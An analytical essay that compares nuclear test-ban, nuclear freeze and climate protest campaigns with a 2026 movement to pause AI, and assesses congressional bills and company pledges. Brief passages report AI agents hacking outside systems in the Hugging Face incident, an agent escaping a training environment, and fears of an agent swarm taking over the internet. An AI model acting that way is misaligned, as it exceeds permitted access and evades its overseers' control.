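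The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) started in 1957 with newspaper advertisements. On 1 November 1961, Women Strike for Peace held a one-day strike. *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* (Robinson, 2021) gives the usual estimate of 50,000 women in 60 cities, but notes that it came from organisers and that the group's own historian could not verify it. The women wore hats and white gloves, brought their children and campaigned for "Pure Milk Not Poison". When a congressional committee looking for communists summoned them in 1962, supporters handed the witnesses roses.

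Public support for a test ban was less steady than the campaign for one. In late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue a pause in testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had begun the year before. By July 1961, as tension rose over Berlin, a Gallup poll found two-to-one support for testing, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Soviet Union resumed its tests weeks later, and the United States followed.

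In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Two senior American officials gave protesters much of the credit. History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored* quotes Glenn Seaborg, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, on the "persistent pressure" from leaders and movements around the world. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, said SANE, Women Strike for Peace and Pauling were the main influences on him. Seaborg's agency carried out the tests, so he had little reason to flatter its critics.

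Leaders had other reasons to want a test ban. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) uses declassified documents to show that Kennedy wanted one largely to stop more countries, above all China, from getting the bomb. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both sides. But the same documents show how much public opinion abroad had worried Eisenhower, Kennedy's predecessor. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his advisers in 1954, when he was considering a pause in testing.

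In *Looking Back*, the historian Lawrence Wittner describes how Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-chair of SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Cousins also helped draft the speech in which Kennedy announced new talks. Kennedy presumably chose him for his contacts as well as his following, but Wittner thinks leading a popular movement increased Cousins's influence.

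Protest had much less effect on the treaty's terms. SANE and Women Strike for Peace wanted an end to all testing, but the governments could not agree on how many inspections would be needed to detect underground explosions, so the treaty did not ban underground tests. It reduced fallout in milk, but the arms race continued. Boyer reports that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, though this comparison exaggerates the increase because testing was paused for nearly three of the earlier years.

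The treaty also ended much of the movement. In 1959, 64% of Americans had named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, and by 1965 only 16% did. The Student Peace Union's conventions had once drawn hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in spring 1964, and the group disbanded. Boyer attributes the decline partly to the treaty, which made the danger look smaller, and to the move to underground tests, which gave people nothing to see or taste. He also cites experts' discussion of strategy in language few outsiders could follow, and cheerful publicity about nuclear power stations, which made atomic energy seem less threatening.

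### Forsberg's proposal

The next mass campaign began in 1979, when American peace groups were asking only the United States to stop building nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a researcher on defence and disarmament, told them that most Americans would agree if they asked the Soviet Union to stop too. Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* proposed that both countries freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. She explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the idea had to be "simple, effective and bilateral".

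Forsberg and a colleague planned to win over peace groups first, then large organisations, then the wider public, and only then bring the issue into elections. Impatient supporters in western Massachusetts put the nuclear freeze on the ballot in November 1980, and the measure won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted. An organiser there, interviewed for WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*, called the ballot question a "marvelous tool for educating people", because it gave volunteers a reason to hold house meetings about a subject that otherwise seemed abstract and distant.

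President Reagan, who took office in January 1981, unintentionally helped the campaign. His administration expanded the nuclear arsenal, and one official said people could survive a nuclear war if they had enough shovels to dig shelters. In October 1981, Reagan said a limited nuclear war was possible. By then, fear of war was spreading well beyond the usual activists, according to *The SDI, a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement*.

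Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, follows the campaign through 1982. In March, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze. The New York march on 12 June drew nearly a million people according to Wittner, but 500,000 to 750,000 according to Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*. That autumn, the Freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, covering about a third of American voters. It won in nine of the states and lost in only three of the localities.

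Polls in 1982 and 1983 found that an average of 72% of Americans supported a freeze, but Overpeck notes that roughly as many doubted the Soviet Union would honour one. Opponents concentrated on that doubt. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* called the proposal a false answer to a real problem, and Reagan said it would leave the country open to nuclear blackmail. He also claimed that foreign agents had helped to start the campaign, but the FBI's report did not support this.

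In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a resolution supporting a nuclear weapons freeze. This was the movement's greatest success in Congress, but the resolution only called for negotiations and did not itself cut any weapons. Later that month the House voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Republican-controlled Senate rejected the freeze. Democrats put it in their 1984 platform but lost 49 states to Reagan that year.

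### Why the missiles went

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. These included the cruise missiles that half a million Dutch people had protested against. It was the first time the two countries had agreed to abolish a whole class of nuclear weapon, and they scrapped nearly 2,700 missiles under the treaty.

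Wittner attributes much of this to public pressure, and he has good evidence that the pressure worried the White House. Reagan's communications director recalled that officials saw the Freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". The national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, led a group from several departments that sent officials around the country to argue against the Freeze. In April 1982, soon after a freeze resolution reached Congress, Reagan began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The next month he proposed talks on long-range weapons. In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

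Some on Reagan's side thought he had given in to the pressure. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* quotes a conservative campaigner who complained that "the 'peace' movement has co-opted the administration".

Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, used statistics on the whole Cold War, supported by case studies, and found that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of American decisions to seek talks on strategic arms. Such a study cannot easily rule out other causes, because people protest most when war seems close, and presidents have their own reasons to negotiate then. The finding also concerns the decision to seek talks, so it provides little evidence about what the talks produced.

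In a speech in November 1981, Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its new missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. The Soviet Union came round to the offer five years later, and it became the 1987 treaty. According to History News Network, on the day of the speech Richard Burt, a State Department official, chuckled as he told the British peace campaigner Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from her movement's banners. The administration meant the offer more to quiet its critics than to disarm the Soviet Union, but protesters had still helped bring it about. They were mainly Europeans, because the American Freeze movement had hardly begun to grow.

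Supporters of Reagan's military build-up explain the treaty differently. They argue that the Soviet Union gave up its missiles only because NATO had installed new ones, starting in November 1983, despite the protests. If the marchers had stopped the deployment, they say, NATO would have had nothing to trade. But Gorbachev's two predecessors faced the same missiles and the same offer and walked out of the talks, so military strength can explain why the Soviet Union had something to gain from a deal, but not why the deal came in 1987.

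Gorbachev's rise to power in March 1985 explains the timing better. He wanted to end an arms race that the Soviet economy could not afford, and he met Western peace campaigners often. He later told a Western newspaper that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of doctors, scientists and antiwar organisations. He had diplomatic reasons to say so, but Evangelista independently concludes in *Unarmed Forces* that international networks of such groups at times supplied ideas and information that pushed Soviet policy towards moderation.

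Reagan's own views also mattered. He had disliked nuclear weapons for years and privately wanted to abolish them, and he accepted a treaty that several of his former officials and many conservatives opposed. He may have needed less pushing than the campaigners supposed.

Peterson (2011), in *Peace through strength*, complains that historians of Reagan tend to leave out the Freeze, while former members have written most of its history, and he doubts that it deserves as much credit as Wittner gives it. A retired arms negotiator and a former government historian who discussed Wittner's account at the Wilson Center broadly agreed with it but differed on important points. The evidence fits a middle position. Protest in Europe helped produce the offer, and protest in America made it harder for Reagan to refuse to negotiate. Neither could make the Soviet Union accept, and by the time it did, the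 American movement had shrunk. The treaty was also not a freeze. Wittner counts the campaign's goals as met by the early 1990s, when both countries had stopped testing and deploying new weapons, but by then the Soviet Union was collapsing.

### A hundred million viewers

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri during and after a nuclear war. About 100 million people watched, a record for a television film. Freeze groups had obtained copies months ahead and prepared discussion guides and viewing parties. One activist boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Conservatives feared that the film would panic the public into disarmament.

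In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone on the evening that *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, was broadcast, both before and after it aired. Views on weapons and nuclear war hardly changed, and records of calls and letters to Congress, the White House and antinuclear groups showed no new wave of activism. The one surprise was that support for Reagan rose, as people rallied behind the president.

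Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, asked about feelings as well as policy and found more change. They surveyed households two weeks before *The Day After* was shown and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought about nuclear war more and more of them intended to act to prevent it, especially if they had watched the film. But they also felt less able to make a difference, thought survival less likely and were less keen to survive a nuclear war.

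Many of these changes also appeared in people who hadn't seen the film, which Schofield and Pavelchak attribute to the publicity around it. Events that week may also have contributed, because the first American missiles reached West Germany and the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks. The two studies are compatible if the film made people gloomier and more alert without changing what they wanted the government to do.

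Reagan wrote in his diary that the film was "very effective and left me greatly depressed". He still went ahead with the European missiles, and a historian interviewed for the Open University's *The Day After 40 years on* thinks it would be an exaggeration to say the film changed the course of the Cold War.

### Why the Freeze faded

News coverage of the Freeze dropped quickly after 1983, and the movement was no longer visible by the late 1980s. The earlier test-ban campaign had collapsed after a partial victory, whereas the Freeze faded after symbolic victories and real defeats. It had won votes in town meetings, referendums and the House, but after it lost in the Senate and Reagan was re-elected, local volunteers had no obvious next step.

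Reagan had also taken over some of the freeze campaign's appeal by talking about peace and by promising, in March 1983, a defence system that would make nuclear missiles useless. Once the superpowers resumed talks in 1985, worried people could reasonably think that someone was dealing with the problem. In 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, and the combined organisation still exists as Peace Action. This fits the pattern Downs described, in which a short period of alarm leaves an institution behind.

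### Twenty years before the marches

The Freeze went from a speech to the New York march in two and a half years. Climate protests took far longer to draw a crowd of that kind. On 23 June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99% sure that recent global warming was not chance variation, and his testimony made front pages. Governments set up an international scientific panel that year and signed a framework treaty for further negotiations in 1992, long before they faced a mass movement.

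The mass climate movement came late partly because large environmental groups already had lawyers, scientists and seats at the negotiations, and for twenty years they mostly used those. In 2009 they helped get a bill capping American emissions through the House, 219 to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. The political scientist Theda Skocpol argued in 2013 that the groups had bargained with companies and legislators in Washington while neglecting to build support across the country, so wavering senators felt little pressure from their constituents. The recession and growing Republican hostility would have made the bill hard to pass in any case.

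The writer Bill McKibben and a group of recent students at Middlebury College in Vermont founded 350.org in 2008. They named it after 350 parts per million, the level of atmospheric carbon dioxide that Hansen considered safe. In October 2009 it coordinated about 5,200 events in 181 countries, and two months later governments left the Copenhagen summit without a binding treaty. 350.org then targeted Keystone XL, a proposed oil pipeline from Canada that the US president could block alone. In 2011 police arrested more than 1,200 people protesting the pipeline outside the White House.

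Organisers counted between 300,000 and 400,000 people at the People's Climate March in New York in September 2014, 26 years after Hansen's testimony. Young Americans founded the Sunrise Movement in 2017, and Extinction Rebellion began in Britain in October 2018, two months after Greta Thunberg's first school strike.

### What climate protest changed

The best evidence is that protest draws attention to an issue. Christopher Barrie and colleagues compared the dates and places of British school climate strikes from 2017 to 2019 with about 2.4 million tweets by members of Parliament and 150,000 parliamentary speeches. After a strike in their constituency, MPs wrote more about the climate on Twitter. They did not speak about it more in Parliament, where a speech is more likely than a tweet to affect a law.

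The 2019 climate strikes in Germany may also have affected votes. Marc Fabel and colleagues used mobile phone data to estimate how many people from each part of the country joined the strikes, and found that the Green Party gained more where more people took part. Children seem to have influenced their parents, and local newspapers wrote more about the environment. Places with many strikers were probably more environmentally minded to begin with. The researchers tried to adjust for this, but no statistical adjustment can do so perfectly.

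The campaign against the Keystone XL pipeline shows that a protest victory can be reversed. Most insiders had expected President Obama to approve the pipeline, but he rejected it in 2015. Trump approved it in 2017, and Biden cancelled it again in 2021, after which the company abandoned the project. Canadian oil kept reaching the United States through other pipelines and by rail, so the effect on emissions was probably small.

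Sunrise came closer to changing a major law. In November 2018 about 200 of its members occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, the incoming Speaker of the House, to demand a Green New Deal, a large programme of public investment in clean energy and jobs. The idea soon dominated Democratic debate, and in 2020 one of Sunrise's founders helped write the party's climate recommendations. In 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, with roughly $370 billion for energy and climate. Independent modellers expected it to bring American emissions about 40% below their 2005 level by 2030, compared with about 30% without it.

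Sunrise helped make climate a priority for the party that wrote the law. It had much less say over the text, which Senate leaders negotiated in private with Joe Manchin, a Democrat from a coal state who insisted on new oil and gas leases. No Republican voted for the law, and in 2025 a Republican Congress cut short many of its tax credits, including those for wind and solar power, so some of the expected emissions reductions may never happen.

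The best evidence that a protest can change the physical environment comes from the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970, in which some 20 million Americans took part. The economists Daniel Hungerman and Vivek Moorthy compared places where the weather was unusually bad that day with other places, much as Wasow used rain to study riots. Where the weather had been bad, people cared less about the environment 10 to 20 years later, and the air contained more carbon monoxide. The result may not carry over to climate protest, because a town can't lower the world's carbon dioxide the way it can clean up its own air.

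### Britain in 2019

Britain is the case that climate campaigners cite most often. From 15 to 25 April 2019, Extinction Rebellion blocked bridges and junctions in central London, and police made more than 1,100 arrests. Parliament declared a climate emergency on 1 May. On 27 June, the government made it law for Britain to reach net zero by 2050, which means adding no more greenhouse gas to the air than it removes.

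Extinction Rebellion's strongest claim is to the first of these. It had demanded that the government declare an emergency, and six days after the protests ended MPs approved a declaration without a vote, though it had no legal force. The share of Britons who named the environment among the country's top three issues also rose that spring to about a quarter, then a record. But Thunberg spoke to MPs and the BBC showed a widely watched documentary on climate change in the fortnight of the protests, so these changes can't be credited to the roadblocks alone.

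The net-zero law is legally binding, but the process that led to it began before Extinction Rebellion's launch. Ministers asked their official climate advisers for a new target on 15 October 2018, two weeks before the launch and after a report by the international scientific panel. The advisers recommended 2050, and the government accepted that date rather than the 2025 deadline Extinction Rebellion wanted. Protest may have made it easier for a Conservative government to act quickly, with little opposition in Parliament.

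Britain's emissions were falling long before 2019. In 2018, before protesters blocked the first bridge, they were already more than 40% below their 1990 level, mainly because power stations had moved from coal to gas and renewable energy. They have since fallen to about half the 1990 level, but nobody has isolated how much of that further decline the protests caused. A target for 2050 also takes effect mostly through decisions that later governments have to make.

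Extinction Rebellion had also demanded a citizens' assembly on climate. Committees of MPs organised one in 2020, but its recommendations were only advisory. Laws passed in 2022 and 2023 gave the police wider powers against disruptive protest, and ministers justified them partly by pointing to Extinction Rebellion and later groups such as Insulate Britain and Just Stop Oil.

### The 3.5% rule

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared more than 300 violent and nonviolent campaigns around the world since 1900. Chenoweth later noticed that no government in the data had survived once 3.5% of its people took part in a protest at its peak, a finding that encouraged Extinction Rebellion's founders. An organiser quoted in Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) said activists treat this as "kind of a golden rule". In the United States today,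 3.5% of the population is about 12 million people.

Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, is much more careful than many who quote the figure, calling it a description of past movements and warning that reaching it guarantees nothing. The uprising that began in Bahrain in 2011 failed even though more than 6% of the population joined. Most successful nonviolent mass movements never reached 3.5%. Large crowds also tend to come after good organisation and wide support, which themselves help a movement succeed. In a passage that the Commons Library reproduces, Chenoweth notes that the people in the streets are usually only the visible part of a much larger movement.

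The campaigns in the data were trying to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or win independence. Such a campaign succeeds when soldiers, police and officials stop obeying orders, and a huge crowd can persuade them that the regime will fall. A climate campaign in a democracy tries to get the existing government to pass a law. The army's loyalty is irrelevant, and ministers can wait for the next election, when the 96.5% who didn't protest can also vote. Protesters under a dictatorship risk being killed, so each one probably represents many more silent sympathisers than a marcher in London.

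The sociologist David S. Meyer makes a similar objection in *The 3.5% fallacy* (Politics Outdoors, 2025) and adds that lawsuits, elections and conversations at home matter too. *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* criticises Extinction Rebellion for building a strategy on the 3.5% figure, though its author sympathises with the movement.

Some policy campaigns have succeeded with far fewer people than others that failed. If 50,000 women did strike for peace in 1961, they were about 0.03% of Americans, and they got a test-ban treaty within two years. The march in The Hague drew nearly 4% of the Dutch population, but two years later the government agreed to take the cruise missiles. The missiles never arrived because Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty first.

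## How AI compares with climate and nuclear weapons as a cause

AI campaigners can learn from the nuclear and climate campaigns only where the problems are alike. Their task looks easier in some ways, because far fewer people would have to stop what they are doing than with climate change, and many of their opponents admit that the danger is real. But they have no catastrophe to point to yet, and they may have very little time.

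| | Nuclear weapons | Climate change | Existential risk from AI | For a movement on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Hiroshima, fallout in milk | Floods, fires, heatwaves | Hacking incidents, but no catastrophe | Hinders |
| Expert agreement | Near-total on what the bombs do, little on strategy | Near-total on the cause | Very little | Hinders |
| Time available | Unknown, since war could start any day | Decades | Perhaps a few years | Hinders |
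| Simple measure or demand | Number of warheads; "freeze" | Degrees, tonnes of carbon dioxide | "Pause", with no agreed measure | Mixed |
| Clear opponent | Governments | Fuel companies | A few companies with famous leaders | Helps |
| Daily dependence on the product | None | Very heavy | Growing | Helps for now |
| Who must stop | Mainly two governments | Nearly every country | About a dozen companies, mostly American and Chinese | Helps |
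| Checking compliance | Satellites, seismometers, inspections | Fuel statistics, satellites | Easy to count large data centres, hard to see what runs in them | Hinders |

### Harm, proof and something to count

Anti-nuclear campaigners could show people photographs of Hiroshima. The nearest equivalent for AI is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked outside systems, but it injured nobody and did little economic damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such an accident would make the danger visible, but it might come too late to help a movement that needs years to grow.

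Climate strikers could tell politicians to listen to the scientists, but AI campaigners can't easily do the same, because half the researchers who answered the 2023 survey put the risk at 5% or less. This disagreement probably matters less than the lack of visible harm. Near-total agreement among climate scientists did not stop Republicans from turning against climate policy, and the nuclear freeze movement drew its huge crowd in New York even though many experts called a freeze naive.

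The older campaigns also had things to count or measure. Anti-nuclear campaigners could count missiles, and 350.org took its name from a measured level of carbon dioxide. "Pause AI" fits on a placard just as well, but somebody has to decide which systems it covers. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, counts as superintelligence any AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A lawyer could argue that some of today's models already qualify. OpenAI prefers perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which is more precise but which most marchers would not understand.

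### Who would have to stop

AI's biggest advantage as a cause is that it is closer to nuclear weapons than to climate in how few actors would have to change. In the 1980s two governments owned well over nine-tenths of the world's nuclear warheads. To stop global warming, nearly 200 governments and billions of people have to change how they get their energy.

However, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a passage by Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If American companies stopped alone, Chinese companies might catch up within a year. It could take them longer if they depend on copying American models, but a pause of several years would need China's agreement.

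Sanders compares such an agreement to the one Reagan reached with Gorbachev (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Reagan's inspectors could count missiles and watch factory gates. AI inspectors could also find large data centres and count their chips, but from the outside they would struggle to tell whether a building was running a chatbot or training its successor. Better methods also reduce the number of chips a model needs. Governments would probably have to let inspectors into the companies themselves, and in 1963 a dispute over inspections kept underground tests out of the test-ban treaty.

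Ordinary people give up nothing when governments scrap missiles, but cutting emissions affects how they heat their homes and get to work. Under a freeze on AI, people would keep the chatbots they already use and lose only improvements they have not yet seen. That advantage may shrink as employers plan around the next model and as pension funds buy shares in Anthropic, which is now listed on the stock market.

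Some people may want limits on AI even if they find it useful. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben still considers the greenhouse effect by far the biggest threat to the world, but in *A human environmentalism* (2026) he also argues for shutting down AI. This is partly because he thinks it threatens billions of lives and partly because it takes over things people find meaning in doing themselves, a reason that doesn't depend on any forecast of catastrophe.

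### Opponents who share the warning

Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb were among the first to warn about it, but they weren't selling it. The heads of AI companies are warning the public about a product they are racing to improve. In September 2026, a leaked draft of Anthropic's stock market prospectus contained a warning to investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

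These warnings give campaigners a simple argument. Sanders told reporters that if the leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Climate campaigners never had anything as useful from the head of an oil company. It also makes people angry that the leaders keep developing the products they warn about, and anger is more likely than fear to lead people to protest.

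But an executive who describes the danger can also offer to deal with it. Amodei proposes "pacing", which he says does not mean halting training or technical progress. Reagan weakened the Freeze by talking about peace himself, and people worried about AI may likewise decide that the companies have the problem under control. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that some people in AI safety still divide the companies into "good guys" and "bad guys", although he thinks all the companies are in the same race. A movement that can't agree whether Anthropic is an ally will find it harder to direct that anger.

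### Whether a movement can grow fast enough

Amodei thinks AI has been advancing much faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). He gives 6 to 12 months for the arrival of an AI swarm that could take over the internet. If PauseAI's crowds kept doubling every seven months, a rally of 1,000 people would grow to between about 1,800 and 3,300 in that time. The nuclear Freeze campaign took two and a half years to build up to its great march, and the climate movement took decades.

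Rapid progress helps campaigners in some ways. It produces news and accidents, and it prompts people who once thought superintelligence was 50 years away to reconsider. It also makes a late start less harmful if Amodei is right that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. That is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but diplomats could have used the time to design inspections and negotiate with China, which didn't require a powerful model.

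Sanders and Casar's bill would deal with the shortage of time by halting development of advanced AI while a new federal department writes the rules under which it could resume. Most regulation lets companies continue while officials write the rules.

### Genetically modified crops and the slave trade

Campaigners sometimes cite Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops as proof that the public can stop a profitable technology. American shipments of modified soya began reaching Europe in 1996, the year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Shoppers had little reason to trust official assurances about food. Greenpeace and others pressured supermarkets, which removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products within a few years. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and its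 farmers still grow very few.

The supermarkets gave in easily because ordinary soya was available and genetically modified soya offered shoppers nothing they wanted. Chatbot users get something they value, so a boycott would be harder. Opponents of the crops also had an advantage because companies could not sell a new one until European governments approved it. AI companies can usually release a model without prior approval, so a licensing law would give AI campaigners a similar advantage.

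Europe's refusal of genetically modified crops did not stop farmers elsewhere, who were planting about 190 million hectares of them a year by 2019. Europeans who disliked the crops could tolerate their being grown abroad, but a superintelligence built abroad could still kill Europeans. Large scientific reviews have since found the approved crops as safe to eat as others, so the success of the campaign against them is not evidence that its warnings were right.

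Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK prefers the comparison with British abolitionists, who, he told Transformer, took on a trade that was "deeply embedded in the economy". The abolitionists changed public opinion quickly. They founded their committee in London in 1787, and five years later Parliament received 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures. But Parliament did not ban the slave trade until 1807, partly because war with revolutionary France made the government suspicious of popular movements. Ending slavery itself in most of the British Empire took about three more decades, and taxpayers paid £20 million to compensate slave owners.

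Defenders of the slave trade argued that France would take over any business Britain gave up, much as opponents of an AI pause now talk about China. Parliament eventually acted alone, then used treaties and the navy to press other countries to follow, which is encouraging for anyone who wants one country to go first. But the abolitionists could still succeed after twenty years of defeats, though the delay was terrible for the people enslaved in the meantime. Campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years think they have much less time. The abolitionists could also describe what was happening to living people, some of whom, such as Olaudah Equiano, told their own stories.

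### The bills in Congress

Sanders and Casar's bill comes closest to what campaigners want. Besides the pause, it would permanently ban superintelligence and commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

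Coxon's resignation cannot have caused the bill, because *Irreplaceable* quotes a Sanders press release about the bill dated 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. Street protest is also an unlikely cause, because no AI march had drawn more than a few hundred people by then. Sanders could draw on earlier warnings from scientists and company staff, and on the Hugging Face incident. He also had an electoral motive. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now." Campaign organisations may have supplied the idea, since the Future of Life Institute had called for a ban eleven months earlier.

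Cappelletti gave Sanders and Casar's bill "long odds" in a Republican Congress. In mid-September senators were also considering a safety bill from Josh Hawley and a "kill switch" bill from another Republican, John Kennedy, but no vote was scheduled on any of the three (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce theirs, though in a House with a Democratic majority.

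Three newer bills probably have better prospects. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, which members of Congress published or revised around the start of December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that tests advanced models and can block dangerous ones, and none would override stricter state laws. MONITOR would go furthest by requiring approval before any release. SAFE AI is still a discussion draft, but one of its sponsors, Celeste Maloy of Utah, is a Republican.

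Polls, the midterms and the year's accidents are the most likely reasons for these bills. The bills are closer to the independent safety standards that most Americans support than to the freeze that students demanded in October. Members of Congress had also just seen voters reject data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on them. Protesters who ask for a freeze may still make compulsory testing look moderate, as research on radical flanks would predict, but nobody has tested whether that happened here.

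### Governors, the White House and Parliament

The September warnings most visibly hurried politicians who might run for president. On 18 September, ten days after Coxon's post, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. Four days later, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI. Cappelletti describes several possible candidates rushing out proposals in those weeks. Newsom could act so quickly partly because he only had to bring forward an existing law.

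President Trump responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and Trump described it as "morally binding". Basu presents it as the administration's response to a series of safety failures. The staff warnings had also made AI safety a public dispute that Trump had reason to settle, but there is no sign that marches influenced him. Hashim and colleagues report that his AI task force has since told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, so the accord has had some practical effect.

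Trump also hosted the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that month, and the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This is far short of a treaty, but the United States and the Soviet Union also set up a hotline before they agreed to limit any weapons.

In Britain, campaigners can take much more of the credit for the results, but the results are weaker. More than 60 politicians signed PauseAI UK's letter about Google DeepMind, and by December 2025 ControlAI had persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians to support binding rules for the most powerful AI. Those politicians signed because campaigners contacted them, and they did so long before Coxon resigned. But signing doesn't oblige them to vote for anything, and neither effort has yet produced a law. The signatures also owe more to lobbying than to protest, since PauseAI's British protests were still tiny when most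 of the politicians signed.

### What the companies have promised

A letter from AI company employees asking for tools to pace AI had 1,386 signatures by mid-September, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Amodei borrowed the letter's title phrase for his 12 September essay, in which he called for a slowdown and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to employees'.

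Amodei gave recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face incident as his reasons. He did not mention Coxon, but he was unlikely to credit a man who had just accused his company of gambling with people's lives. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a New York Times report, which notes that the essay appeared days after the resignation. The warnings probably affected when he published, and perhaps how much he promised, even if he was already worried.

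Staff have power over AI companies that marchers lack, because a company can ignore 200 protesters outside its office more easily than the loss of 20 good researchers to a rival. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the practices.

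Anthropic has begun working with the evaluators. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, so PauseAI can't count any of this as agreement with its demand.

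Voluntary promises are also easy to withdraw. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison of evaluators working inside Anthropic to officials working inside banks, because banks accept those officials only when the government insists. Evaluators who share an office with much better-paid Anthropic staff may also hope for a job there.

An accident had the most direct effect at OpenAI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's statement that it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an agent escaped from a training environment in September. Sam Altman then asked the UN Security Council for shared international standards.

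On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every leading company should be willing to make the same commitment. The proposal partly resembles the conditional pause that Stop the AI Race had demanded since March. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

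The proposal probably wasn't a response to PauseAI's largest rally, which drew about 1,000 people nine days earlier. OpenAI had experienced the escape in September, its chief scientist had suggested shared limits the week before the proposal, and a Congress more willing to regulate was about to take office. Companies that expect a law have good reason to propose its terms first. As of early December, the proposal remains an invitation to other companies. Altman and Brockman have not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that didn't comply.
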